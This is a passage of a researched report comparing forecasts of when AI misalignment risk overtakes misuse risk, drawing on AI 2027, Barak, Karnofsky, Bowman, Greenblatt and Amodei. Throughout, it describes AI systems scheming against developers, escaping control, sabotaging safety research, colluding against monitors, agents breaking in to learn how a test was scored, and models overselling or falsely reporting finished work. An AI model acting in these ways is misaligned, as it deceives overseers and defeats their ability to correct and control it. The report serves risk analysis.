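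Their main reason was a study by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company's models had gained benchmark points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the story. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model.

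The estimate is less certain than the change in the forecasts might suggest. 凤凰网 reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, and that the public version of METR's study leaves out its evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The forecast dates also vary by method. Lifland and colleagues get February 2027 when they fit their full model to the 1.7 figure, but simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

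None of these dates is a forecast of when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. The story links them to that crossing, because Agent-4 is both the first superhuman AI researcher and the first system to scheme against its developer. If that link holds, the November forecasts again put the crossing in or near 2027. The authors still seem to think it does, since they write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

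Moving every event in the scenario by the same number of months would leave their order unchanged, but some of the events have already happened, so their dates are fixed. The safeguards that developers added in 2025 suggest that misuse risk began roughly when the scenario said it would. The speed of AI research now determines how long misuse remains the larger risk, with faster research shortening that period. A delay would also give researchers longer to work on alignment, which might break the link between the first superhuman AI researcher and the first scheming system. Misalignment risk would then overtake misuse risk much later than the scenario's timeline suggests, or not at all.

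### Working backwards from 2030

Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, starts from a bad outcome and asks what could have caused it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doesn't mean the year literally and thinks it could as well be 2035 or 2040. He sorts the possible causes into five overlapping families:

- catastrophic misuse, mainly through cyberattacks or biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons
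- catastrophic misalignment and loss of control
- concentration of power among a few people
- a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine

He gives no dates or probabilities for the separate families, so the essay doesn't state when misalignment risk would overtake misuse risk or give enough information to infer a date. But its claims about how each risk will change over time lead to a different picture from the one in *AI 2027*.

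Barak expects AI to help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers. Software is insecure partly because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to fix bugs, and this tradeoff matters less as code becomes cheap. AI could also prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain errors. A hospital or city hall that can't afford a security team could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night. In the short run, however, attackers may adopt AI sooner.

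If he is right, the risk from AI-enabled hacking will rise and then fall, even as models keep improving. Misalignment risk could then overtake the risk from this kind of misuse without increasing.

He is less sure about biology. Lack of knowledge holds attackers back more with bioweapons than with other weapons of mass destruction, since many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. He also thinks that as open models steadily improve, developers won't always be able to keep this knowledge from attackers. Refusals therefore delay attackers, and governments should use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and prepare to develop vaccines faster. Misuse risk from biology would then depend on whether these defences are ready before open models can provide the missing knowledge.

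He argues that defenders could win many contests by having more computing power than attackers, if intelligence scales with computing power and the defenders use it wisely. The advantage would help much less against misalignment, because a misaligned system would be running on the defenders' own computers.

### Bounded misalignment

Barak considers the story in *AI 2027* much more realistic than the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which a single AI escapes and takes over. The *AI 2027* story needs no sudden jump in ability, and its companies and officials behave plausibly. But he thinks the last few years have made it less likely, because current models don't misbehave the way Agent-4 does.

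Current models do lie, cheat on tests and ignore instructions, but their failures are usually related to the task. A model asked to do X may satisfy the letter of the request and miss the point, or, in trying to do X, break rules that any sensible person would have kept. It doesn't usually pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak calls this pattern "bounded misalignment", though he says he has neither defined it precisely nor shown that it is the main kind of misalignment.

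If misalignment is bounded, developers can use AI to monitor AI. The model doing a task and the model checking it won't work together towards a hidden goal, because neither has one. Adding monitors then helps, since three independent monitors that each miss 20% of failures would together miss only 0.8%. If the monitors were colluding with the model, adding more would achieve nothing. Developers could also use their strongest models as monitors, whereas OpenBrain has to rely on the older Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4.

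Barak argues that ability alone doesn't produce scheming, and cites as evidence an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan on a problem that people gave it. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model working on a mathematics problem has little to gain from deceiving anybody. Even if misalignment is bounded, agents may still collude. METR found that OpenAI agents coordinated on a break-in in July 2026, apparently to learn how their own test was scored, a goal closely related to the task.

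The other obvious objection is that models might already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. Barak's answer is to monitor models throughout training, to give developers a chance to catch scheming while a model is still bad at it. He expects to see warning signs if the world is on the path to something like Agent-4.

But OpenBrain also gets warning signs from the noise experiment, the probes and an internal memo, and in the race ending it continues anyway because its rival is two months behind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues could therefore agree with Barak about whether scheming is detectable. The harder question is whether a company in a race would stop on suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and bounded misalignment in today's models has little bearing on that.

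Barak also replaces the sequence of separate agents with one continuously changing system, Agent(*t*), whose level of misalignment follows a differential equation. He doesn't specify the equation, but the simplest version is

d*M*/d*t* = *kM*, which gives *M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × e^(*kt*)

where *M* is the level of misalignment, *M*₀ is its starting value and *k* is its growth rate. He finds it hard to believe that *k* will be exactly zero, so misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with effort and investment, without any new discovery.

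Suppose misalignment risk is proportional to *M* and starts at a tenth of misuse risk, which stays constant. If *k*, the growth rate of *M*, is positive, misalignment risk catches up after ln(10)/*k*, or a little over three doublings. If *k* is negative, it never does. So two people who agree about both risks today could disagree about whether misalignment risk will ever overtake misuse risk, only because they disagree about the sign of *k*.

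The weak step in this calculation is treating risk as proportional to misalignment. A system that is half as misaligned as its predecessor but has access to weapons or runs a company's AI research may well be more dangerous. Barak warns that even bounded misalignment could cause extreme harm in such settings. For misalignment risk to fall, alignment has to improve faster than the stakes rise, which is much harder than making *k* negative.

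### A catastrophe with no single cause

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be the hot mess. In his example, people blame AI for large job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their best customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government stops companies from releasing new models to the public. The best models now work only on AI research and national security. News leaks that some of them have acted in the outside world without permission. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

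Misuse comes before misalignment in this scenario, as it does in *AI 2027*, but the catastrophe is the war at the end, which counts as a structural risk under DeepMind's scheme. The terrorist attack matters mainly because it leads the government to restrict the models. The restrictions reduce misuse, but they also prevent outsiders from examining the most capable systems, which Barak thinks makes silent failures more likely.

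This is a problem for any comparison of only two risks. If most of the danger comes from combinations like this one, misalignment could overtake misuse while both remain smaller than a third risk the comparison omits. A forecaster could also assign the war to misuse, because a terrorist attack set it off, or to misalignment, because leaks about disobedient models added to the panic. The crossing point would then depend more on that classification than on AI itself.

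### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that a particular order of events is consistent. *AI 2027* does this well because it has to give each system abilities, goals, users and overseers that fit together month by month. As a result, it describes a period that the general argument for misuse coming first tends to skip, when AI could already survive independently but did not have the goal of doing so.

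A consistent story can still put the two risks in an unlikely order. In an equally consistent story, terrorists could use a downloadable copy of Agent-1 in 2026, and governments could then halt AI research before anybody builds Agent-4. In another, the training of Agent-4 might work. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story depends on ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. The order of the two risks can be much more probable than that, because many other stories may share it, but readers can't tell how many from a single story.

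The two endings of AI 2027 don't provide a probability either. Both depend on a 6–4 vote, but this doesn't mean they are about equally likely. The authors wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending by asking what would be most likely to leave people in control from the same starting point.

Readers can check AI 2027 against events, which is an advantage over arguments that make no dated predictions. When Lifland and Kokotajlo did so for 2025, they found most of the qualitative predictions on pace but quantitative progress slower than predicted. However, they could mostly check only the speed of AI progress. The scenario has misalignment risk overtaking misuse risk in late 2027, and AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. Its account of October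 2027 involves guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

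## Nearcasting essays and estimates set at capability levels

Forecasters changed their dates for advanced AI several times during 2026, and any estimated date for misalignment risk overtaking misuse risk has to change with them. Some writers avoid this by tying the risks to stages of AI development, such as the point at which AI can do all of an AI company's research. Their estimates can stay the same when AI progress speeds up, though someone still has to estimate when each stage will arrive.

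### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a series of essays using a method he called nearcasting, which means planning for transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He used "transformative AI" to mean systems that could dramatically speed up science and technology. He took the name "nearcasting" from "nowcasting", in which election analysts work out who would win if people voted today.

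Whether a plan for AI helps or does harm often depends on which theory of the future is right, and Karnofsky found it hard to judge how serious misalignment would be for a technology that might be decades away. Assuming an early arrival removes much of the guesswork and focuses attention on cases where people would have the least time to react. He admitted that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected parts of any nearcast to look silly later.

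His own nearcast follows an imaginary company, Magma, and holds four things fixed:

- Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year.
- It trains its systems on many kinds of task, with people giving roughly a thumbs up or a thumbs down to what the system does.
- It can delay for 6 to 24 months to make a system safer without a competitor deploying a similar one first.
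- Little else has changed. Researchers still can't say much about what goes on inside a model, and AI can't yet fully automate science.

Going from such a world to transformative AI in about a year implies a fast takeoff, and Karnofsky thought the real one would probably be slower. How much this matters depends on what AI transforms first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes one path on which AI speeds up AI research and little else, so AGI arrives in a world much like today's. On another path, AI transforms the economy first, and governments may already be struggling to keep up when somebody builds AGI. People would then probably have had much longer to misuse powerful AI before Karnofsky's story begins.

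### Misuse as the last problem

Karnofsky's essays take up misalignment first and misuse last, which is the reverse of the usual order. He divides events into three phases.

In the first phase, Magma has not yet built a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Its main worry is that it will unwittingly train a system that has its own goals and takes control. Waiting is also dangerous, because a less careful company may deploy something worse.

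The second phase starts once Magma has a powerful system it can trust. The danger then comes from incautious developers elsewhere. Magma works with an imaginary international agency to patch security holes, look for signs of rogue AI systems and share alignment methods. If these measures can't contain the danger, the agency might ask governments to shut down reckless projects, by military force if necessary.

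In the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is low worldwide, and the main risks come from people misusing systems that do what their users intend. Karnofsky expected some people and governments to try to seize power and perhaps lock in a bad world permanently.

An incautious developer doesn't want its system to turn against anyone, so the risk in the second phase still counts as misalignment under DeepMind's definition. The essays therefore put misalignment ahead of misuse in the first two phases and behind it in the third, which implies a crossing in the opposite direction from the one this report is about. Karnofsky gave no date or probability for this crossing. It happens only if Magma and the agency succeed, because otherwise there is no third phase.

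This order is compatible with misuse also coming first, because the nearcast starts only about a year before transformative AI. The threat of a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a pathogen falls mostly in the earlier years, which the essays leave out. If those years are included, misuse leads at first, misalignment overtakes it as AI becomes transformative, and misuse regains the lead if alignment works. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* follows a similar sequence. But this longer sequence is an inference, and misuse comes last partly because of what Karnofsky chose to write about. He called the topic relatively unexplored and treated it only briefly, although he wanted developers to start building in resistance to misuse during the second phase.

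### Six tripwires

Two years later, Karnofsky (2024) moved from phases to specific abilities. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed six "tripwires", abilities for which a developer should have strong safeguards in place or else delay. Each had to be an ability AI might acquire fairly soon. The threat behind it also had to have a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion.

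| Ability | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Misuse by individuals and small groups |
| Lifting several middling state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts | Misuse by states, or an accidental release |
| Lifting a middling state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Misuse by states |
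| Finding valuable software vulnerabilities far faster | Misuse by hackers and states |
| Making professional persuasion far more effective for each dollar spent | Misuse in politics, and at the extreme a rogue AI manipulating people |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Rogue AI, sudden shifts of power, and faster progress on the other abilities |

Karnofsky uses "rogue AI" to mean a misaligned system that seeks power. He associates this risk mainly with the last tripwire on his list, AI that could stand in for the top research teams. Those teams had at most a few hundred people each in 2024, and such AI might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Methods of building AI could then change so quickly that systems became more likely to develop dangerous goals at about the time they became superhuman. He wanted developers to have a plan for avoiding and detecting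 this before they crossed the tripwire, ideally one that alignment researchers widely agreed on.

Karnofsky did not say in which order AI would cross the tripwires, so his sketch gives no point at which misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. Later events partly show the order. In his companion paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024), Karnofsky judged that even the best models probably could not yet greatly increase the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons. During 2025, several developers became unable to rule this out. Whether AI has also crossed the research tripwire depends on how large a speedup counts as dramatic. Karnofsky's baseline was the pace of progress in 2022–2024, and METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's models have recently been improving almost twice as fast as before. If a near-doubling is enough, AI may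 have reached the two tripwires within two years of each other.

Even so, the research tripwire is a poor marker for when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. Automated research would also produce AI that is better at weapons and hacking, so both risks would rise after that tripwire.

Karnofsky has since put more weight on this last tripwire. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, its president and co-founder. In an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he named AI research as the main thing to worry about and called cyberattacks and persuasion overrated risks. That downgrades three of the six tripwires, all mainly about misuse. He still gave no date or capability level at which misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk.

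He put the odds of things going well at roughly even, assuming people remain reckless. His hopeful scenario starts with roughly human-level AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't uniformly seek power. A few months of work from such systems could equal millions of person-years of research on alignment and related problems before superintelligence arrives. If that research succeeds, misalignment risk might never rise very far.

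His pessimistic scenario would be harder to detect. He told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong. It could be helpful and honest while it waits for people to put it in charge of more and more. Misalignment risk could then overtake misuse risk without any measurable increase in bad behaviour.

### The Checklist

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would have to do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, though he wrote that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He grouped the tasks into three chapters by how capable the company's best models are. He matched the chapters to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are tiers of protection for increasingly dangerous models.

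In Chapter 1, AI can't yet replace people in every remote job. Models have reached ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps the early part of ASL-4. Developers need better security for the first models with a real chance of enabling catastrophe, largely to keep criminals from stealing the weights and disabling the safeguards. Bowman thought developers could tolerate a little misalignment at this stage, because nobody would trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and people would probably catch a misbehaving system before it caused a global catastrophe.

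In Chapter 2, AI can do all remote work, including AI research, but people can roughly follow how it does it. The developer uses it to work out how to align its successors. In Chapter 3, AI is broadly superhuman. If it is misaligned, it may be able to undermine the developer's safety measures quickly and decisively. The developer therefore needs an essentially perfect solution to alignment, or to a related problem, before Chapter 3 starts.

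Bowman did not claim that misalignment overtakes misuse between Chapters 2 and 3, though readers might infer it from this. He called it an open question how much of the risk at ASL-3 and ASL-4 comes from direct misuse, from misalignment, and from indirect routes such as research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Those two levels cover most of the first two chapters, so on his account misalignment might already be the larger risk in Chapter 1. He also gave no estimate of misuse risk for Chapter 3, when anyone who controlled a superhuman system could do far more damage with it. He took the list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

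The length of Chapter 2 matters a great deal for misalignment risk. If it lasts only a few months, the risk could rise steeply before the research meant to reduce it is finished. Bowman thought AI far beyond human level might follow human-level AI within a few months or years. A reply to *The Checklist* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, proposed aiming for more than three years between AI that people can safely defer to and the point when competition forces developers to build substantially superhuman AI.

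Anthropic's alignment researchers were not confident in 2025 that they would meet Bowman's condition. They thought it unlikely that anyone would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that anyone would know they had succeeded. This makes it more likely that misalignment risk will exceed misuse risk by Chapter 3, but it is not evidence of how large misuse risk would be by then.

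### Measuring capability by research speed

Unlike Karnofsky and Bowman, who give stages, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives numbers. His April 2025 post on why misalignment risk grows with capability estimates the risk at three levels of an AI R&D multiplier.

He defines the multiplier in another post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A multiplier of 3 means that AI helps a company build more powerful AI as much as having its employees work three times as fast would. The definition lets the company spend as much on running its AI assistants as it spends on salaries. The multiplier covers only labour, and research also needs computing power for experiments, so tripling the labour doesn't triple the speed of research.

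The multipliers in *AI 2027* measure the speed of algorithmic progress itself, so a 10 there describes a more advanced system than a 10 on Greenblatt's scale. A simple formula gives a rough conversion:

speed of progress = (labour multiplier)^α

where α is the importance of labour relative to computing power, and the amount of computing power stays fixed. If the two matter equally, α is 0.5 and a labour multiplier of 10 speeds up progress by about 3.2 times. In *AI 2027* that is roughly the level of Agent-2.

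The same formula suggests that the first of Greenblatt's three levels may be close. With α at 0.5, the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's figures for Anthropic corresponds to a labour multiplier of 2.9. Values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 give multipliers from 3.8 down to 2.1. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guesses that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working as if they were 1.6 times faster in April 2026, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. That figure covers only engineering, so the multiplier for all research labour could differ.

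All these figures are uncertain. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data come mostly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI has automated. They propose also tracking measures such as the capital share of research spending. Until companies publish figures like these, outsiders can't tell with much confidence which of Greenblatt's levels AI has reached.

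### Why the risk grows with capability

Greenblatt gives three reasons for expecting more capable systems to carry more misalignment risk.

The first is that they are more likely to be egregiously misaligned without anyone noticing or training it out. Reasoning that people can't read makes this more likely, and he expects AI to get better at such reasoning as it becomes more capable. He also expects developers to rely more on training over long tasks, and perhaps on designs in which a model passes its reasoning forward as numbers instead of words. He thinks both would make misalignment more likely.

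The second is that people will use the systems more and give them more freedom. In early 2025, companies kept AI away from most high-stakes work, largely because it wasn't good enough to be worth using there, and people checked the output when mistakes would have serious consequences. More capable systems will probably run by themselves at enormous scale, because that will be very productive as long as they work as intended.

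The third is that a more capable system is better at gaining power or doing damage. While still doing its assigned job, it might quietly weaken the company's computer security or sabotage safety research. It would also be better at escaping the company's control. But even if a company were completely reckless and its AI escaped easily, the AI would still need a great deal of ability to outcompete humanity and take over the world.

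These reasons compound, because the risk can be roughly modeled as the product of the chance that a system is misaligned, its opportunities to do harm, and its chance of success when it tries. If each of the three doubles, the risk grows eightfold. Greenblatt expects the risk to grow fastest around the point when AI can make large parts of human mental work obsolete.

Most arguments for misuse coming first rely on the third reason, since their premise is that a misaligned system needs more ability than an attacker's assistant does. Greenblatt's second reason depends partly on what companies choose to do. A company could delay the point at which misalignment overtakes misuse by tightly restricting its AI, but it would give up much of the productivity that made the AI worth building.

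### From 0.25% to 25%

Greenblatt's guesses assume that the AI systems have roughly the properties he considers most likely at each level.

| AI R&D multiplier | Misalignment risk if "basically unmitigated" |
|---|---|
| 3 | As bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover |
| 10 | As bad as about a 5% chance |
| Full automation, with people no longer adding much | As bad as a 25% chance |

The risk grows twentyfold between the first two levels, then another fivefold by full automation. For the twentyfold increase, each of the three factors in the rough model above would have to become about 2.7 times as large.

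A risk is "as bad as" a 0.25% chance of AI takeover if a person would be willing to exchange it for such a chance. The risk can include lesser harms, each weighted by how bad it is, so a 1% chance of a disaster a quarter as bad as takeover would count as 0.25%. The figures therefore measure expected harm. They apply to levels of capability rather than periods of time, so they can't be read as yearly hazards. The estimates don't specify how quickly a company passes through each level.

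"Basically unmitigated" means that the company makes no special effort against egregious misalignment that isn't obvious, but still does whatever is useful for other reasons. It would presumably still train its models to follow instructions, since customers want that. The figures therefore include some ordinary alignment work, so a misuse estimate for models with no safeguards at all would not be fairly comparable.

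Greenblatt gives no curve for misuse risk, so inferring a crossing point from his numbers requires a second source that measures misuse risk in the same unit. Even a rough misuse figure might show where the crossing falls, because his misalignment figure rises a hundredfold across the three levels. If misuse risk stayed equivalent to between 0.25% and 25% of a takeover, the crossing would fall somewhere between a multiplier of 3 and full automation.

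He calls the numbers very uncertain and quite sensitive to the exact properties of the systems, which people will be able to inspect once the systems exist.

### Misaligned before dangerous

Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become plausible, with more than a 5% chance of arising naturally, well before the overall risk becomes large. By large he means more than 3% as bad as AI takeover, if developers take no focused countermeasures. Between those two points, there could be systems that might well be scheming but have too little ability or freedom to do much harm.

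*AI 2027* is compatible with Greenblatt's account, although it seems to have the reverse order, since Agent-2 may be able to escape eight months before any system turns against OpenBrain. Greenblatt is talking about when misalignment becomes a serious possibility, and a 5% chance that Agent-2 is hostile fits a story in which it turned out to be mostly aligned. Escaping also requires much less capability than taking over.

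Because of this gap between plausible misalignment and serious danger, the first convincing case of a scheming model might come while misuse is still much the larger risk. Greenblatt makes a similar point about "trustedness evaluations", which test whether a model could plausibly be egregiously misaligned. He values them less as an alarm than he once did. If they go off long before most of the risk arrives, they do little to show when the danger is greatest, and by then AI will be so obviously powerful that the case for worrying will be easier to make. He still thinks the tests can show which weaker models developers can trust to monitor stronger ones.

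All of this depends on whether people can read the AI's reasoning. If models keep thinking in mostly legible language, egregious misalignment might become plausible only once AI is very capable and widely used, and the gap would shrink or disappear. The total risk would also be substantially lower. Legible reasoning would therefore delay when misalignment overtakes misuse, and it is one of the few conditions on which Greenblatt and *AI 2027* plainly agree.

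### What Greenblatt has estimated since

Greenblatt doesn't appear to have published new values for the three levels, but several later estimates are relevant. In a Q&A that Redwood Research published, he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%. He put the chance of any catastrophe that massively reduces the value of the future at about 50%, which includes the 35% as well as human power grabs.

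That leaves about 15% for everything else. So on his figures, misalignment ends up well ahead in cumulative risk, even if every other catastrophe counts as misuse. If misuse ever leads on this measure, misalignment must overtake it at some point. This crossing is inferred and has no date, but it is firmer than most because both figures come from the same person and use the same threshold for catastrophe. The figures cover only disasters that ruin the long-term future. Greenblatt also seems less worried about power grabs than Davidson and Finnveden, who consider them comparable in importance to AI takeover.

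The totals depend heavily on how much effort goes into reducing the risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most favourable case, and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, which lies between them, a small team inside the company has a little computing power to spend on safety. The tenfold range from A to E is wider than the fivefold rise between a multiplier of 10 and full automation, so effort could move the crossing point by more than one step on his capability scale.

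Plan E also shows how much of the risk lies beyond that scale. His 25% refers to AI that is only just capable of automating AI research. Treating it as a probability, and treating Plan E as roughly the same as "basically unmitigated", later systems would need about a two-in-three chance of taking over to bring the total to 75%:

1 − (0.75 × 0.33) ≈ 0.75

So a misuse risk that was still ahead at full automation could fall behind soon afterwards, if misuse didn't grow just as fast.

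Greenblatt has also moved his estimate for full automation earlier. In his 2026 essay on software engineering, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised the chance of it by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, but warned that these guesses were unstable. In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast the same year, his median was 2031. Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher several years earlier, in 2027, though the two milestones aren't identical. The new dates don't change the risk Greenblatt assigns to each capability level.

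### Disagreement about the reasons

Published replies to the estimates have mostly questioned Greenblatt's reasons, not his numbers. One commenter on the Redwood Research post saw no real difference between freedom that people give an AI and power that it gains. Greenblatt answered that people give the freedom intentionally, whereas the AI gains the power in a way its developers don't want, probably by subterfuge. The commenter then described a clever middle manager who always cooperates with a passive chief executive and still ends up running more and more of the company.

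If a system gathers power while doing just what its developers intend, the danger would count as structural under DeepMind's scheme, not as misalignment. Some of the danger from giving AI more freedom might therefore count as neither misuse nor misalignment, and misalignment would then overtake misuse later than a broad reading of the estimates suggests.

Another commenter thought the reasons reinforce one another. People can oversee weak systems fairly well in training and in use, but oversight gets harder as systems improve, and systems learn the wrong goals when oversight during training is flawed. If so, the chance of misalignment might rise faster than it would from opaque reasoning alone.

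*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay from November 2025, rejects the idea that greater capability brings scheming. It argues that current models aren't smart enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, that nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world, and that such thoughts should have started to appear by now if they were going to. This is reasonable evidence about models whose reasoning people can read, but Greenblatt also expects less trouble from those models. The evidence tells us much less about models with opaque reasoning, for which his estimates are higher.

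Greenblatt sees plenty of misalignment in current models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he complained that they oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. That looks more like Barak's bounded misalignment than deliberate scheming. But automating AI research means handing over many such tasks, including the research meant to keep the next systems aligned.

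## Dated statements by AI company leaders and researchers

Greenblatt ties his numbers to capability levels, but most leaders of AI companies talk about years and months. Dario Amodei has discussed the timing of both misuse and misalignment several times since 2023, so readers can compare the gaps he has put between them. He has never said when misalignment risk will overtake misuse risk, so every gap below is inferred from his dates.

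### Two to three years for misuse, no date for loss of control

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI risks for a US Senate subcommittee by how soon he expected them. He described bias, privacy problems and misinformation as present or imminent. He thought that in two to three years AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. In the long term, systems that act on their own might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

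He got the two to three years by extrapolating a trend. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply power by about 6 to 20 each year, or by 32 to 8,000 over two to three years.

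That range is too wide to show what a model will be able to do in a laboratory, so Amodei also relied on a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Anthropic and the experts found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the harder steps in causing biological harm, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, models two to three years later would fill in all of them.

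In his 2023 Senate testimony, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave no date for loss of control. He called the long-term risks abstract and distant, and thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, by treating nearer risks as practice. According to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), he told the senators that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He therefore put misuse first, but didn't say by how much. This order doesn't quite compare misuse with misalignment, because his long-term category also included people misusing highly autonomous systems.

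### From years to months

In April 2024 Amodei thought models might become able to copy themselves and survive outside anyone's control sometime between 2025 and 2028, according to This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. That range overlaps with his window for misuse, mid-2025 to mid-2026. A misaligned system would need this ability to survive by itself, but a model that has it may have no inclination to use it, like Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, so the estimate isn't a date for misalignment risk.

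By March 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI might cross the misuse threshold within months. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic's models were at the company's safety level 2 and might reach level 3 that year. A level-3 model, he said, could let an unskilled person do things with biological or chemical weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Without countermeasures, the number of people able to do such things might grow from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He also thought AI acting against human interests could threaten everyone, but called this speculative for the time being. He was 70–80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields, which he expected to take two to four years.

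In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei treated misuse and misalignment as two worries about the same "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought might be only one or two years away. He suspected that hidden flaws from training were especially likely to emerge when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it then has many more ways to act and to hide its actions. This links misalignment to the arrival of powerful AI, though he denied that misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles. Misuse could come sooner, since Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to bioweapons.

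In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that serious cyber risks were already here. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks, his term for the dangers of misaligned AI, "may not be far behind". He no longer wanted to approach loss of control indirectly, and proposed a law under which outsiders would test powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk of any of these kinds.

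Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down. That summer a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked another company's computers during a test, and he argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

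The horizons in the following table are measured from the date of each statement, and a danger that has already arrived counts as zero months away. The misalignment horizons for the March 2025 and January 2026 statements are Amodei's dates for powerful AI, assuming that serious misalignment risk arrives with it.

| Date of statement | Misuse horizon | Misalignment horizon | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
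| July 2023 | 2–3 years, above all in biology | Long term, no date | Unknown |
| March 2025 | Perhaps within the year, in biology | 2–4 years | About 1–4 years |
| January 2026 | Cyberattacks already happening, biology close | Perhaps 1–2 years | About 1–2 years |
| June 2026 | Cyber risks here, biology perhaps soon | Perhaps not far behind biology | Short, no figure |
| September 2026 | Already a risk, no new date | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |

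### How much of the change is time passing

Between March 2025 and September 2026, the midpoint of the misalignment horizon fell from 36 months to 9. The time between the two statements accounts for 18 months of that 27-month drop. The other nine months come from a change in the forecast date, which moved from March 2028 to June 2027.

Amodei's date for powerful AI has been fairly steady. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he extrapolated recent progress and arrived at 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he still thought powerful AI was likely if the trend continued for another year or two. His willingness to date misalignment has changed more. He gave no date in 2023, but by September 2026 he gave a timeframe in months.

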